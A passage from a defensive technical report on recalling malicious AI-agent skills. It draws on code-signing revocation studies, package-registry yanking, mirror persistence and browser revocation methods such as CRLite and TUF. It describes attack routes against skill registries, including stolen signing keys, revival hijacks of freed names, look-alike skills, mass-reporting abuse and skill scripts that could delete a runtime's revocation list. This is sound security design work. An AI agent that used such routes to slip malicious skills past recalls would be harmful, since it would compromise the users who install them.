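Revoking from day 40, when the authority acts, leaves both malicious skills valid. Day 30 is the right date only if skill D was the first one the thief signed, which investigators could easily assume if they have found D but not B. Revoking from day 10 stops both malicious skills and spares skill A, but the authority has to know when the theft happened. Revoking from day 0 is safe whatever the date of the theft, but it disables all of the publisher's work.

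None of these dates blocks skill B while sparing skill C, because the publisher kept using the key after the theft. To spare skill C, the publisher would have to sign it again with a new key and get the new signature to users. It seems to be common for owners to keep using a stolen key. Zhao and colleagues found that 77.78% of stolen certificates were still used to sign harmless files after the theft, which suggests that the owners had not noticed it.

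An early effective date also can't undo what happened before the revocation. All four skills pass the check until day 40, and they keep passing on any machine that hasn't received the revocation.

If the publisher was malicious from the start, there is no honest work to protect, so the revocation should cover everything the key ever signed. This is called a hard revocation. A soft revocation covers only what the key signed from some later date onward.

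### How well Windows revocations have worked

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, measured how long certificate authorities took to revoke certificates used for malware. A revocation list gives the date each revocation takes effect but not the day its entry first appeared, so the researchers checked 215 lists every day from April to September 2017 and recorded 2,617 new revocations. They used data from the security firm Symantec and VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, to find malware signed with those certificates.

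The average delay between the first detection of the malware and the revocation was 171.4 days, but the median was 38 days, so some very long delays raised the average. Both figures are well above the industry's standard limit of seven days, but that limit starts when someone alerts the authority, and the researchers could not tell when that happened. The study also left out certificates that the authorities never revoked.

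The researchers checked effective dates using a different set of 1,022 revoked certificates. Authorities had used soft revocation for 891 of them, and in 45 cases had chosen a date later than the first known malware signature, which left 250 malicious files valid. The worst date was 1,019 days too late. The paper's summary table lists higher totals, 62 certificates and 402 files, with no explanation.

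These errors are probably undercounts, because nobody sees all the malware. Kim and colleagues estimated the gap with a method biologists use to count wild animals. If one source has *n*₁ of the certificates used for malware, another has *n*₂, and *p* appear in both, the total is roughly *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *p*. For example, if the sources have 100 and 80 certificates with 20 in common, the estimate is 400, although they have only 160 between them. Kim and colleagues found that Symantec and VirusTotal together had seen only about 36.5% of the estimated total. The true share may be lower still, because security firms exchange samples, which increases the overlap and reduces the estimate.

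This is a good reason not to set the effective date at the earliest known malware, since an earlier malicious signature may well exist.

The newer study by Zhao and colleagues suggests the problem has persisted. They collected more than 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files, most of them signed after 2017. Certificate authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the 11,797 certificates that attackers had used for malware. Among 1,354 revoked certificates whose dates the researchers could check, 322 had an effective revocation date that was too late, which left the signatures on 2,792 malicious files valid.

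Authorities had used hard revocation for 941 of those 1,354 certificates, and a hard revocation can't be dated too late. So all 322 errors must be among the other 413, an error rate of 78%. This suggests that when a certificate has signed malware, a guess at the date of the theft is often wrong. Kim and colleagues found a rate of 5% for soft revocations, but the studies chose their certificates differently, so the difference doesn't show that authorities have become worse at setting dates. A recall scheme for skills should probably use hard revocation by default and restore the sound skills afterwards. Most skills are small folders of text, so signing them again takes little work, though the new signatures still have to reach users.

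A public log could avoid much of the guesswork. Kim and colleagues propose that publishers record every program they sign, much as Sigstore's log already records signatures made through its service. The publisher in the example could then pick out B and D and revoke their digests without affecting A or C. This works only if verifiers reject any signature missing from the log, because otherwise the thief could leave the malicious ones out.

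### Who could hold the power to revoke

The publisher is the obvious first choice to decide what to revoke, since it knows which releases are genuine and which have defects. But a malicious publisher won't revoke its own skills, and an honest one may have lost interest or gone out of business. Someone who steals the publisher's key could also revoke its sound skills.

A registry can act against a publisher who refuses to cooperate, and it can see everything an account has uploaded, but it has no record of skills that users copied from elsewhere. The company behind a runtime can cover those too, because its software can check any skill it loads. However, that company may have a commercial interest in blocking a competitor's skills. The same organisation can run both the registry and the runtime. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has ClawHub as its official registry.

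An employer's power to revoke a skill is the easiest to justify because it covers only the employer's own machines. A state has the widest reach because it can order any of the others to act. It may be the only one able to force the recall of a dangerous skill that its publisher and users want to keep. But it could also recall a skill for political reasons, for example because the skill helps people get around censorship. A legal requirement to name the exact skill and give a reason that a court can review would limit this, but only in countries with independent courts.

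Relying on one party to revoke is risky, even if everyone trusts it, because it may lose the ability to do so. Zhao and colleagues call a certificate a "ghost" if attackers have abused it but its issuer can no longer revoke it. This can happen when the issuer's own certificate has expired, because Windows requires that certificate to back the revocation. Of 9,725 unrevoked abused certificates, 3,789 met the conditions for being ghosts. In one case, Windows blocked a malicious file signed with such a certificate, but other malware from the same signer still passed the signature check. A scheme for skills should name a successor who can revoke a publisher's skills if the publisher disappears.

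### False positives, mass reporting and central control

Reviewers often disagree about which skills are malicious. Koi flagged about 12% of the skills it examined on ClawHub, while *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or about 2%. An early Bitdefender analysis, cited by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, put the share at about 17%. The audits did not cover identical sets of skills, but different standards probably explain part of the gap. *ClawdPwned* counts a skill that collects credit card details and makes purchases by itself as likely malicious. A shopping skill might need to do both, so a reviewer would have to judge whether it misuses the details.

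A mistaken finding does more damage if it triggers action against everything a publisher has released. ClawHub's *Security + Moderation* describes such a rule. If the registry's static scanner, which checks files without running them, flags one skill as malicious, ClawHub automatically hides all of the publisher's skills, and future uploads also start out hidden. An administrator can lift the hold after a false positive.

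The usual remedy is to have separate actions for a version, a skill and an account. Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation*, a listing of a skill written for the registry's staff, describes commands for revoking one version, deleting a skill and banning a user, each of which requires a reason. Deletion starts with a trial run, which produces a code the moderator needs to go ahead. But a ban both stops the user from publishing and hides all their skills. If an attacker has taken over an honest account, it would be better to freeze new uploads and revoke only the releases since the takeover.

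Mass reporting is another way to get a harmless skill removed. After ClawHavoc, OpenClaw's founder added a feature that automatically hides a skill once enough users report it. Antiy gives the threshold as three users, while OpenClaw's docs give it as more than three. Each user can have up to 20 active reports, so four accounts could hide 20 skills. If reports stop counting as active once a skill is hidden, the same accounts could then hide 20 more. OpenClaw requires a reason for each report, lets moderators restore hidden skills, and can ban people who abuse the system.

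Those safeguards may be enough for hiding a skill, which mainly affects new users and is easy to reverse, but they are too weak for a revocation that disables copies people already depend on. User reports should lead to a review, and only the reviewer's findings should justify a revocation.

The hardest objection to answer is that revocation centralises control, and anyone who can revoke a skill on every machine is an attractive target for hackers, governments and competitors. One remedy is to require several signers, for example three out of five people at different organisations, so that stealing one key or pressuring one person is not enough. But collecting signatures takes time, and attackers can move quickly. According to Antiy, seven attackers released 386 malicious skills on ClawHub on 31 January alone. A compromise would be to let one signer impose a block that ends after 48 hours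 unless two others confirm it.

Competing lists also reduce the power of any one organisation. Koi's Clawdex tool checks installed skills against the firm's own list of malicious ones. If runtimes let users and employers choose which lists to follow, a careless or biased list could lose followers, though users who chose badly would be less protected.

A public log of revocations makes misuse and mistakes easier to spot. Each entry should give the target, the effective date, the reason and the signers, and nobody should be able to remove it. In Windows code signing, Kim and colleagues found 278 certificates that authorities had added to revocation lists and later removed. One authority traced the removals to a flaw in its system that dropped certificates once they expired, even though their signatures on malware could still be valid. In an append-only log, lifting a revocation would need a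 new entry with its own reason.

Certificate authorities often don't give useful reasons for revoking a certificate. Zhao and colleagues found specific reasons for only 21.72% of the revoked certificates that attackers had used for malware. Without a reason, others can't tell whether the publisher's older releases may still be sound.

A publisher also needs a way to contest the decision. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, publishers can download the scan results for a blocked version, and people locked out by a ban can use an appeal form. Its *API and trust* adds that owners can request a new scan and that their appeals should explain what has changed or why the flag is wrong. For a revocation, someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal, and there should be a deadline. The skill would normally stay blocked during the appeal if the evidence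 points to malware, but a disputed defect might justify only a warning. If the publisher wins, the correction has to reach every machine that received the revocation.

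## Withdrawing a skill from a registry

The quickest step in recalling a skill is to withdraw it from the registry that distributes it. Package registries have withdrawn releases for years, and most of their rules are meant to avoid breaking projects that already use a release. Skill registries have adopted some of these rules but not others.

### How package registries withdraw a release

In Rust's registry, crates.io, an owner can yank a version. According to *cargo-yank(1)*, yanking removes the version from the index but leaves its files available for download. Cargo, Rust's package manager, won't choose a yanked version for a new project, but it will keep using one that a project's lockfile already names.

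Suppose a package's owner yanks version 1.2.0 after discovering that it steals passwords. Developers who start new projects after that get a different version, but a developer whose lockfile names 1.2.0 can still install it again when setting up an old project on a new laptop.

Python's registry works in a similar way. *PEP 592* (Stufft, 2019) proposed yanking so that authors could in effect delete a file without breaking things for people who had pinned that exact version. It leaves the details to each installer but suggests two rules. Under one, the installer ignores a yanked file unless the user has asked for that exact version and nothing else matches. Under the other, the installer uses a yanked file only if a lockfile already specifies it, and doesn't add yanked files to new lockfiles.

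PyPI follows the first rule. PyPI's *Yanking* recommends yanking a release that is, for example, broken or accidentally incompatible with an earlier one. A user who has pinned such a release has probably already found out whether it works for them, so leaving it available does little harm.

npm, the JavaScript registry, originally let owners delete releases outright. In March 2016, after a dispute over the name of another package, a developer removed more than 250 packages at once. One was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly through other packages, and their builds began to fail. Someone else published an identical replacement within about ten minutes, but numbered it 1.0.0, and many packages asked specifically for 0.0.3. The failures stopped only after npm restored the original, about two and a half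 hours after it had disappeared.

npm then restricted deletion. Its policy lets an owner unpublish a package within 72 hours if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have only one owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. The owner of a popular package therefore can't delete it and can only mark it as deprecated, which shows a warning at installation. npm's own staff can remove malware at any time, and they usually put an empty placeholder under the name so that nobody else can take it.

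In the Go language, authors withdraw a version by publishing a newer one that contains a retract line:

```
retract v1.2.0 // Sends invoice data to an outside server.
```

Go's tools then skip v1.2.0 when they look for the latest version or an upgrade. Projects that already require it keep building, though some commands print a warning. Only someone who can publish new versions of the module can retract one, so the directive is useless against a malicious author.

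PyPI also has a stronger measure for suspected malware, called quarantine. Since August 2024, its administrators have been able to hide a project from installers and stop its owner from changing it while they investigate. They can release the project if the report was wrong. By the end of that year they had quarantined about 140 projects and released only one, which suggests that they had used quarantine mainly on clear cases.

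The table compares the five measures. A pinned install here means a fresh download by someone whose project names the exact version.

| Measure | New installs | Pinned installs | Copies on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yank on crates.io | Avoid the version | Still work with an existing lockfile | Not affected |
| Yank on PyPI | Avoid the version | Still work | Not affected |
| Unpublish on npm | Fail | Fail, unless a local cache has the files | Not affected |
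| Retract in Go | Avoid the version unless someone requests it by number | Still work, sometimes with a warning | Not affected |
| Quarantine on PyPI | Fail | Fail | Not affected |

The last column is the same in every row because package managers contact the registry only to install, update or check packages, and running an installed program doesn't involve the registry.

### How long withdrawn releases stay in use

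Hao Li, Cogo and Bezemer (2022) studied yanking on crates.io in *An Empirical Study of Yanked Releases in the Rust Package Registry*. They found that 9.6% of packages had at least one yanked release, and that the proportion of yanked releases rose between 2014 and 2020. They also found that 46% of packages had directly adopted at least one yanked release, and that 1.4% of releases had a dependency that Cargo could no longer resolve.

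The 1.4% figure suggests that yanking mostly avoids breaking builds, as intended. The 46% figure is less alarming than it looks, because owners often yanked releases that were not dangerous. Some had made a mistake in the version number, and others wanted to show that a different package had replaced theirs. A runtime that treated every yank as a safety warning would therefore raise many false alarms. A registry needs to record the reason for each withdrawal in a machine-readable form.

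Even after a registry deletes a malicious package, other servers may still offer it. Many companies and universities run mirrors, which are copies of a registry that give their users faster downloads. A mirror that fetches new files but never checks for deletions will keep everything the registry removes. Guo and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code in PyPI Ecosystem*, collected 4,669 malicious package files and checked mirrors around the world for packages already reported as malicious. More than 72% stayed on mirrors for an extended period after their discovery.

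In 2025, the security firm Socket described a related problem in Go. An attacker had published a malicious imitation of BoltDB, a popular database package, in 2021, and Go's public mirror saved a copy the first time someone requested it. The attacker then pointed the GitHub tag to harmless code. Anyone who inspected the repository saw nothing wrong, but the mirror continued to serve the malicious version for more than three years. The mirror keeps its copies so that authors can't break or alter a release that others depend on, but this also meant that changing the source had no effect on what users downloaded.

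Nobody appears to have measured mirrors of skill registries in the same way, but skills are at least as easy to copy. They are small and mostly text, and their licences often allow anyone to redistribute them. ClawHub, for instance, releases every skill under a licence that allows reuse without crediting the author.

### What ClawHub does when it removes a skill

On ClawHub, an owner or moderator can delete a whole skill, which hides it but keeps the data so that they can restore it later. OpenClaw's *CLI* also describes a command that permanently deletes one version, so that nobody can restore it or publish it again. Only the owner can use this command, and only on an older version, so an owner who wants to delete a defective latest release has to publish a replacement first.

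Moderators have more precise controls for plugins, which are larger packages that extend OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *HTTP API* describes two states that block a single release. "Quarantined" means the release is awaiting further action, and "revoked" means it was once trusted on ClawHub but no longer is. Both states are stricter than a yank and closer to what a recall requires, because the server does not supply the file even to someone who requests that exact version.

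A user who already has the skill is unlikely to notice that it has been withdrawn. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, OpenClaw checks a community skill's status before installing or updating it, and refuses releases that ClawHub has marked as malicious or blocked. It skips this check for official publishers, so the check would not stop a malicious release from a stolen official account. Users can check an installed version with `openclaw skills verify`, but they have to think to run it.

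A program can check installed skills by sending ClawHub a list of up to 100 skill versions, and ClawHub returns the current security verdict on each. OpenClaw designed this for programs such as its own control panel, so someone who opens the panel may see that a skill has failed. But the program has to request the verdicts and identify the installed versions. ClawHub offers a separate lookup that can help identify them by matching a fingerprint of the local files to a published version.

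ClawHub emails publishers when its scanner flags one of their versions as malicious. It advises people against installing hidden or revoked listings, but OpenClaw describes no similar notice to people who have already installed the skill. Those users would also have to remove it themselves with a command-line tool, which they may need to install first. By contrast, some plugin marketplaces can have delisted plugins uninstalled automatically.

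Many people can be in this position. Rotifer, which scans ClawHub's most popular skills, found that two of the top ten had disappeared from the registry within a week. The 50 skills in its scan had more than 3.5 million downloads in total, though this overstates the number of users because one person can download a skill many times. A skill can also disappear for harmless reasons, but people who had installed either one would still have good reason to want an explanation.

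If someone tries to download a deleted version of a skill, ClawHub's server returns code 410 ("gone"). This is more informative than the usual "not found" because it confirms that the version once existed. But the response doesn't include a reason for the deletion, so the user can't tell whether the owner was tidying up old releases or had just discovered a serious flaw.

### What happens to a freed name

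Deleting a skill can make its name available to someone else. An attacker who registers a freed name can publish a new release and wait for the previous owner's users to update. *Skills registry threat models* (2026) calls this a revival hijack. In 2024 the security firm JFrog estimated that the names of about 22,000 packages removed from PyPI were vulnerable to this attack.

When an owner deletes a skill, ClawHub reserves its name for 30 days and then lets another publisher claim it. The delete command prints the date the reservation ends. *Skills registry threat models* points out that a fixed period lets attackers know when they can claim a name.

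Pinning a version may not help, because a registry's ban on reusing version numbers usually applies to its internal record of the skill, and a new owner starts with a new record. Suppose Alice deletes invoice-check, whose latest version is 1.2.0, and a stranger later claims the name. The stranger can publish malware as invoice-check 1.2.0. An installer can detect the change if the lockfile contains a digest of Alice's release, but not if it contains only the name and version.

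ClawHub reduces the risk by identifying skills by owner as well as name. A request for `@alice/invoice-check` should not return a skill that belongs to someone else. For compatibility, some commands still accept the name alone if only one skill matches it. After Alice's skill is removed, those commands could return a stranger's `invoice-check` if it is the only one left.

The 30-day limit doesn't apply when moderators hide a skill or remove it for security reasons. This exemption is right for a recall, and extending it to every skill that anyone has installed would be safer. Good names would then stay out of use after their owners leave. However, ClawHub already has staff who review disputes over names, including those held by deleted or unreachable owners, so it could release names case by case.

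Keeping the old name can also help users get a replacement. ClawHub lets an owner merge one skill into another, and the old name then redirects to the new skill. An honest publisher could use this to move users from a defective skill to a sound one the next time they update. It would not move users who have pinned the old skill, because ClawHub's update command, like GitHub's, skips pinned skills.

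Reserving a withdrawn skill's name doesn't stop someone from publishing another under a similar name. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill called "clawhub" that posed as the registry's official tool. ClawHub removed it on 3 February 2026, but Snyk found a variant called "clawdhub1" still available, with nearly 100 installations.

### Why skills.sh can only hide a listing

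skills.sh has less to withdraw because it doesn't host the skills it lists. The cloud company Vercel, which runs it, calls it a leaderboard and not a registry in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. Anyone can put a skill in a GitHub repository, and it appears on skills.sh once people install it with the site's command-line tool.

When someone installs a skill from skills.sh, a Claude model automatically reviews it if its contents have changed since the last review. The person whose installation triggers the review therefore already has the new files. If the review finds the skill suspicious or malicious, skills.sh hides it from the rankings and search results. Anyone with the direct link can still open its page, which has a warning at the top.

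Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, also audit the listed skills. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the installation tool shows their results before it adds a skill. The site excludes a skill from the directory entirely only if it fails all three audits. This protects skill authors when one scanner wrongly flags a skill, but a malicious skill can keep its page if it passes just one audit.

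Authors who want to hide or redirect their own listing have to propose a change to a file in Vercel's repository, according to skills.sh's *Contact* page. Otherwise, the directory can become outdated. In *Why is a deleted skill still listed on skills.sh*, a post on Vercel's forum, a user reported that the old page for a skill called docuseal was still live after the skill was renamed, and that a search didn't find the new version.

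skills.sh would also struggle to warn people who had installed a skill. skills.sh's *Privacy* lists what the tool reports at installation: the skill, the type of agent, an approximate time, and a short fingerprint that the site uses to avoid counting the same installation twice and then discards. The site can therefore count installations but has no way to contact the people behind them. This is a reasonable choice for users' privacy. It does mean that any warning has to come through the user's own software, which could check a public list without telling anyone what is installed.

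Because skills.sh identifies skills by their GitHub owner and repository, it also depends on GitHub's rules about reusing names. If a publisher deletes or renames an account, someone else may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository. GitHub blocks this for some popular repositories, but may not block it for a less popular skill.

### Git addresses, clones and ClawHub's backup

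Many skill marketplaces are just lists of Git addresses. Installing a skill from one usually means cloning its repository, which copies the files and their history to the user's machine. The clone stores the repository's address but has no connection to the list.

| Action | New users | Someone who has a clone |
|---|---|---|
| The marketplace removes the address from its list | Can't find the skill there | Keeps the skill and can still fetch updates |
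| GitHub takes down the repository | Can't clone it from that address | Keeps the skill, but updates fail |
| The publisher commits a fix or deletes the skill | Get the corrected repository | Keeps the old skill until the next update |

The first row is particularly bad if the publisher is malicious, because the publisher still controls the repository and can send new malware to everyone who updates a clone, even after the marketplace has dropped the skill. The third row is more promising, because an honest publisher can still reach users who update their clones. Those updates may be rare, since OpenClaw can install a skill directly from a Git address but its update command covers only skills that it tracks through ClawHub.

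Copies of a skill can also spread to other people's repositories. After the July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* warned that the malicious instructions might remain in downstream repositories and aggregators.

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight*, published in February 2026, reports that ClawHub's own database has a public backup in the GitHub repository openclaw/skills. When the OpenClaw team removed a malicious skill from the database, they left it in the backup. Many people clone that repository, so they could receive skills that ClawHub had already taken down. OpenSourceMalware had raised the problem with the team several times without result. By searching the repository for the address of a fake download page, the investigation found 40 malicious skills from two accounts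 that sent users there.

Other marketplaces have also used the repository. *Malware Found in AI Agent Skills*, by airano, describes how an automated review at one of them, SkillHub, flagged five skills from openclaw/skills as malicious. The five had about 1,000 downloads in total. It is not clear whether ClawHub had already removed them from its own listings.

It is also unclear whether OpenClaw has since removed the withdrawn skills from the backup. Its rules now bar outside directories from mirroring skills that ClawHub has hidden or blocked, and the same should apply to its own repository. Deleting the files would protect people who make a new clone and use its current contents. But the skills would remain in the repository's history unless OpenClaw rewrote it, and existing clones would keep them either way. It would be safer to keep the backup private and publish a copy without the skills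 ClawHub has withdrawn.

### Why yanking is the wrong model for a safety recall

Yanking a release keeps it available to existing users who depend on it. In a safety recall, those users are the most at risk, like the developer whose lockfile pinned the password stealer.

A skill registry should reserve yanking for ordinary defects and have a separate "revoked" state for dangerous releases. The registry would refuse to supply a revoked version to anyone, including users who had pinned it. ClawHub's plugin controls already work this way, and PyPI's quarantine does the same for a whole project.

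Refusing to install a revoked skill can stop an automated job that installs its skills afresh on each run, and the person responsible may have no idea why. A mistaken revocation would probably cause less disruption than the removal of left-pad, which did so much damage because thousands of projects depended on it without their developers knowing. People more often choose a skill directly, and an agent can sometimes do the task without it. The risk will grow if skills come to depend heavily on one another. If a skill is revoked for a defect, the publisher can limit the disruption by releasing a corrected version at the same time. If the skill is malware, it is much better for the installation to fail.

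A registry should never let another publisher take the name of a revoked skill, and it should keep the skill's entry in the public revocation log after removing the files. Otherwise, an administrator who finds an old copy on a laptop may have no way to tell whether the skill was recalled or just abandoned by its author.

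## Getting the revocation to machines that hold a copy

After a registry withdraws a dangerous skill, the revocation still has to reach every machine that has a copy. Registries often can't contact the people who installed it, so the runtime has to fetch revocations and compare them with the skills on disk.

Web browsers have the same problem. A website proves its identity with a certificate, but the certificate authority may have revoked it since issuing it, perhaps because someone stole the site's private key. The certificate doesn't show this, so the browser has to find out some other way.

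### Lists, live queries and stapled answers

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, or CRL. The authority signs a file listing the serial number of every certificate it has revoked, and puts the file's address in each certificate it issues. When a browser receives a certificate, it downloads the file, checks the signature and looks for its serial number. The file has an expiry date, so the browser can reuse its copy until then, and the authority has to sign a new file regularly even if nothing has changed.

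To check one certificate, a browser has to download the whole certificate revocation list (CRL) that covers it. Liu, Tome and colleagues collected 2,800 CRLs every day for six months for *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (2015). Half were smaller than 900 bytes, but those covered few certificates. The median certificate's list was 51 kB, and the largest list, from Apple, was 76 MB. An authority can split its list, but GoDaddy used 322 CRLs and the list for its average certificate was still over 1 MB.

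The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query about one certificate. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the authority's server, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The exchange uses about 1 kB, but it typically delays the connection by 100 milliseconds, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. The answer can also be out of date, because browsers reuse it until its end date. *CRLite* by Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues, which first proposed the system Mozilla now uses, found that the median answer for a popular site lasted four days. Let's Encrypt's *New Life for CRLs* (2022) describes browsers that often trusted a certificate for a week after its revocation.

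OCSP also leaks which site a person at a particular internet address is visiting, both to the authority and, because browsers usually send the query unencrypted, to anyone watching the network.

Stapling moves the query from the browser to the website's server, which periodically queries the authority about its own certificate, stores the signed answer and sends it to each visitor along with the certificate. The browser needs no extra connection, and the authority learns nothing about visitors. However, someone with a stolen certificate can keep attaching the last "good" answer until it expires. Larisch and colleagues point out that an attacker on the network can also remove the answer, so the browser falls back to the older methods. Site owners had to turn stapling on, and Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates came from servers that supported it.

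Stapling doesn't suit skills well. A web server can supply a recent revocation status on every visit, but a skill on a laptop has no server to do this. A registry could put a signed "good" status in the folder at installation, but that status would get older every day, and a runtime that required a recent one would in effect be enforcing an expiry date.

### How rarely browsers checked

Liu and colleagues also tested whether browsers used any of these methods. They built 244 test cases, covering different kinds of certificates and failures, and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser passed all of them with its default settings. Internet Explorer made the most checks. Firefox ignored CRLs, and Chrome on a Mac made live checks only for extended-validation certificates, a type that requires stricter identity checks. No mobile browser checked for revocation. The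 Android browsers requested stapled answers and then accepted certificates even when the answer was "revoked".

Certificate authorities had meanwhile revoked more than 8% of the unexpired certificates in the study, mostly because of Heartbleed, a software flaw that could expose a server's private key. According to Liu and colleagues, site administrators see little point in revoking certificates that browsers don't check, and browser makers see little point in checking for revocations that administrators rarely request. Skills could easily end up in the same position, because a registry has little reason to publish revocations until runtimes read them, and runtime developers have little reason to add that feature first.

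Since then, the industry has largely given up on live queries. The certificate authority Let's Encrypt turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of the queries, but it could have kept them by accident or under a legal order. The service was also expensive to run, with about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Google's certificate authority also planned to drop OCSP, but it postponed the change to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

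### Lists pushed to every browser

CRLs have outlasted OCSP because browser makers can now download them, condense them and send the result to every user. Chrome's condensed list is called a CRLSet. Adam Langley, a Chrome engineer, explained on his blog, ImperialViolet (2012), that a pushed list is more secure than a live query because an attacker has to block every update from the moment of revocation, rather than block the network only during the attack.

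That advantage is smaller for skills because a malicious skill is already on the machine, while a web attacker is usually somewhere on the network. As Li and colleagues note, a skill's scripts can run with the user's privileges, so they could delete the list or block the address it comes from. The runtime should keep its list somewhere skills can't write to.

CRLSets are small because Google leaves most revocations out. In 2015, Google capped the file at 250 kB, and Liu and colleagues found that only 0.35% of revocations appeared in it. More than 90% of those were added within two days, but Google added nothing for two weeks in late 2014. It also removed some entries early, typically 187 days before the certificate expired, which meant Chrome could accept those certificates again. According to Mozilla, recent CRLSets are 600 kB and contain about 35,000 of the web's four million revocations.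 The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets* says they are mainly for blocking certificates quickly in an emergency. Google does not publish how it selects the entries.

Firefox takes the opposite approach with CRLite, which covers every revoked certificate in the public logs where authorities record what they issue. Mozilla turned it on for all desktop users from Firefox 137. Users download an average of 300 kB a day, as a 4 MB snapshot every 45 days and small updates in between. Downloading all the CRLs would take 300 MB each time. Mozilla includes every revocation because about half have no stated reason, so it can't reliably pick out the dangerous ones.

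As CRLite replaced live queries, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. Mozilla scheduled Firefox 142 to stop using OCSP for domain-validated certificates, which authorities issue after checking only that the applicant controls the web address. It has also prepared CRLite for Firefox on Android. None of the Android browsers that Liu and colleagues tested checked for revocation.

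| Method | Typical download | Delay after the revocation is published | Who learns what the user visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRL | 51 kB for the median certificate | Up to about a week | The authority, roughly |
| OCSP | About 1 kB per query | Up to several days | The authority and anyone watching the network |
| Stapling | About 1 kB with the certificate | Up to several days | Nobody new |
| CRLSets | 600 kB | A day or two, for the 1% included | Nobody |
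| CRLite | 300 kB a day | About half a day | Nobody |

The delay for CRLs is uncertain. Larisch and colleagues found a median lifetime of seven days, while Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 95% of CRLs expired within 24 hours.

A pushed list is the best model for skills because it is fast and private, and the runtime can check its copy offline.

### How big a skill list would be

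A SHA-256 digest takes 32 bytes, so a list of 10,000 revoked skills would take 320 kB, about as much as Firefox downloads for CRLite on an average day. Digests of all 1,184 malicious packages that Antiy counted on ClawHub would fit in 38 kB. After the first download, a machine would need only the new entries, and 50 of those a day would add 1.6 kB. The list would keep growing because a skill without an expiry date has to stay on it permanently, whereas an authority can drop a certificate from its CRL once the certificate has expired.

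A Bloom filter can store the same information in less space. It starts as a row of bits that are all 0. To add a digest, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a skill, the runtime computes the positions for its digest in the same way and checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the skill is definitely not on the list. If they are all 1, the skill is probably on the list, but other entries may have set the same bits.

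For *r* entries and an error rate of *p*, the smallest possible filter takes about 1.44 × *r* × log₂(1/*p*) bits. With 10,000 revoked skills and an error rate of 1%, that is about 96,000 bits, or 12 kB. But if there are a million good skills, a 1% error rate produces 10,000 false alarms, as many as there are real revocations. An error rate of one in a million would reduce that to about one false alarm, and the filter would take 36 kB.

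Liu and colleagues suggest another remedy for certificates, which is to check the full list after a match before blocking anything. Most certificates don't match, so most connections would not slow down.

At this scale, though, the plain list is better. A 320 kB download is trivial for a machine that runs an AI agent. The list can also include keys and accounts as well as digests, and give the date and reason for each revocation, while a filter can only return yes or no. Anyone can read the list to see what its publisher has blocked, which matters if people are worried about central control.

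### How CRLite removes false alarms

Filters become worthwhile with millions of revocations, because a list of four million digests would take 128 MB. At that scale, false alarms from a filter are a serious problem, which CRLite's original design solves with a series of filters called a cascade. The cascade requires a complete register of everything a user might check, both good and revoked.

Suppose the register has 10,000 revoked skills and a million good ones. The list's publisher builds the first filter from the revoked skills and tests every good skill against it. With the settings Larisch and colleagues recommend, about 7,070 good skills match by mistake. The publisher puts those into a second filter, which corrects the first. The second filter also wrongly matches about half of the revoked skills, so the publisher puts those into a third, and continues until there are no mistakes left.

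| Filter | Skills the publisher puts in | Skills that match by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 revoked | About 7,070 good |
| 2 | 7,070 good | About 5,000 revoked |
| 3 | 5,000 revoked | About 3,540 good |
| 4 | 3,540 good | About 2,500 revoked |

To check a skill, the runtime goes through the filters in order and stops at the first one that does not match. The skill is good if that filter has an odd number and revoked if it has an even number. For example, a skill that matches filter 1 but not filter 2 is revoked, because filter 2 contains every good skill that matches filter 1. When every filter matches, the skill is revoked if the last filter has an odd number and good if it has an even number.

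Larisch and colleagues give the total size as about 1.44 × *r* × log₂(*n*/*r*) + 4.2 × *r* bits, where *n* is the number of skills in the register. For this example, this is about 17 kB, with no errors. Firefox's current version uses a different type of filter and only two levels, because the original design took too much bandwidth.

The guarantee applies only to skills in the register. The publisher never tested users' private skills, so nobody has corrected the filters' mistakes about them. A private skill has about a 0.7% chance of matching the first filter and, if it does, a two-in-three chance of ending at "revoked". The runtime would therefore wrongly block about one private skill in 200, and a company with 400 of them should expect to have two blocked.

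Certificates suit this method because public logs and internet scans cover nearly all of them. Skills have no such coverage, because people write them privately, install them from any Git address and edit them afterwards, and each edit produces a new digest. A cascade could still work for published skills, but the runtime should use it only when it has proof that the skill's digest was in the register, such as an entry in a public log.

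### Numbered and dated lists

Signing the revocation list prevents forgery, but someone can still serve an old copy. If a registry revokes a skill on Tuesday, Monday's list still has a valid signature and does not include the skill. An attacker on the network could replay Monday's list, and a neglected mirror could serve it by accident.

The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for distributing software updates safely, is designed to expose this. It surrounds the files with four kinds of signed metadata, each with a version number and an expiry date:

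- The root file lists the keys that the client should trust for each of the other files, and how many signatures each one needs.
- The targets file gives the digest and length of every file on offer, which here would include the revocation list.
- The snapshot file gives the current version number of the targets file.
- The timestamp file gives the current version number of the snapshot. It is tiny, and the publisher signs a new one often, for example every day.

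A runtime would download the timestamp first. If the snapshot's number has not changed, the runtime can stop there. Otherwise it downloads the new snapshot and targets files, then the list, and checks each one's signature, number and date.

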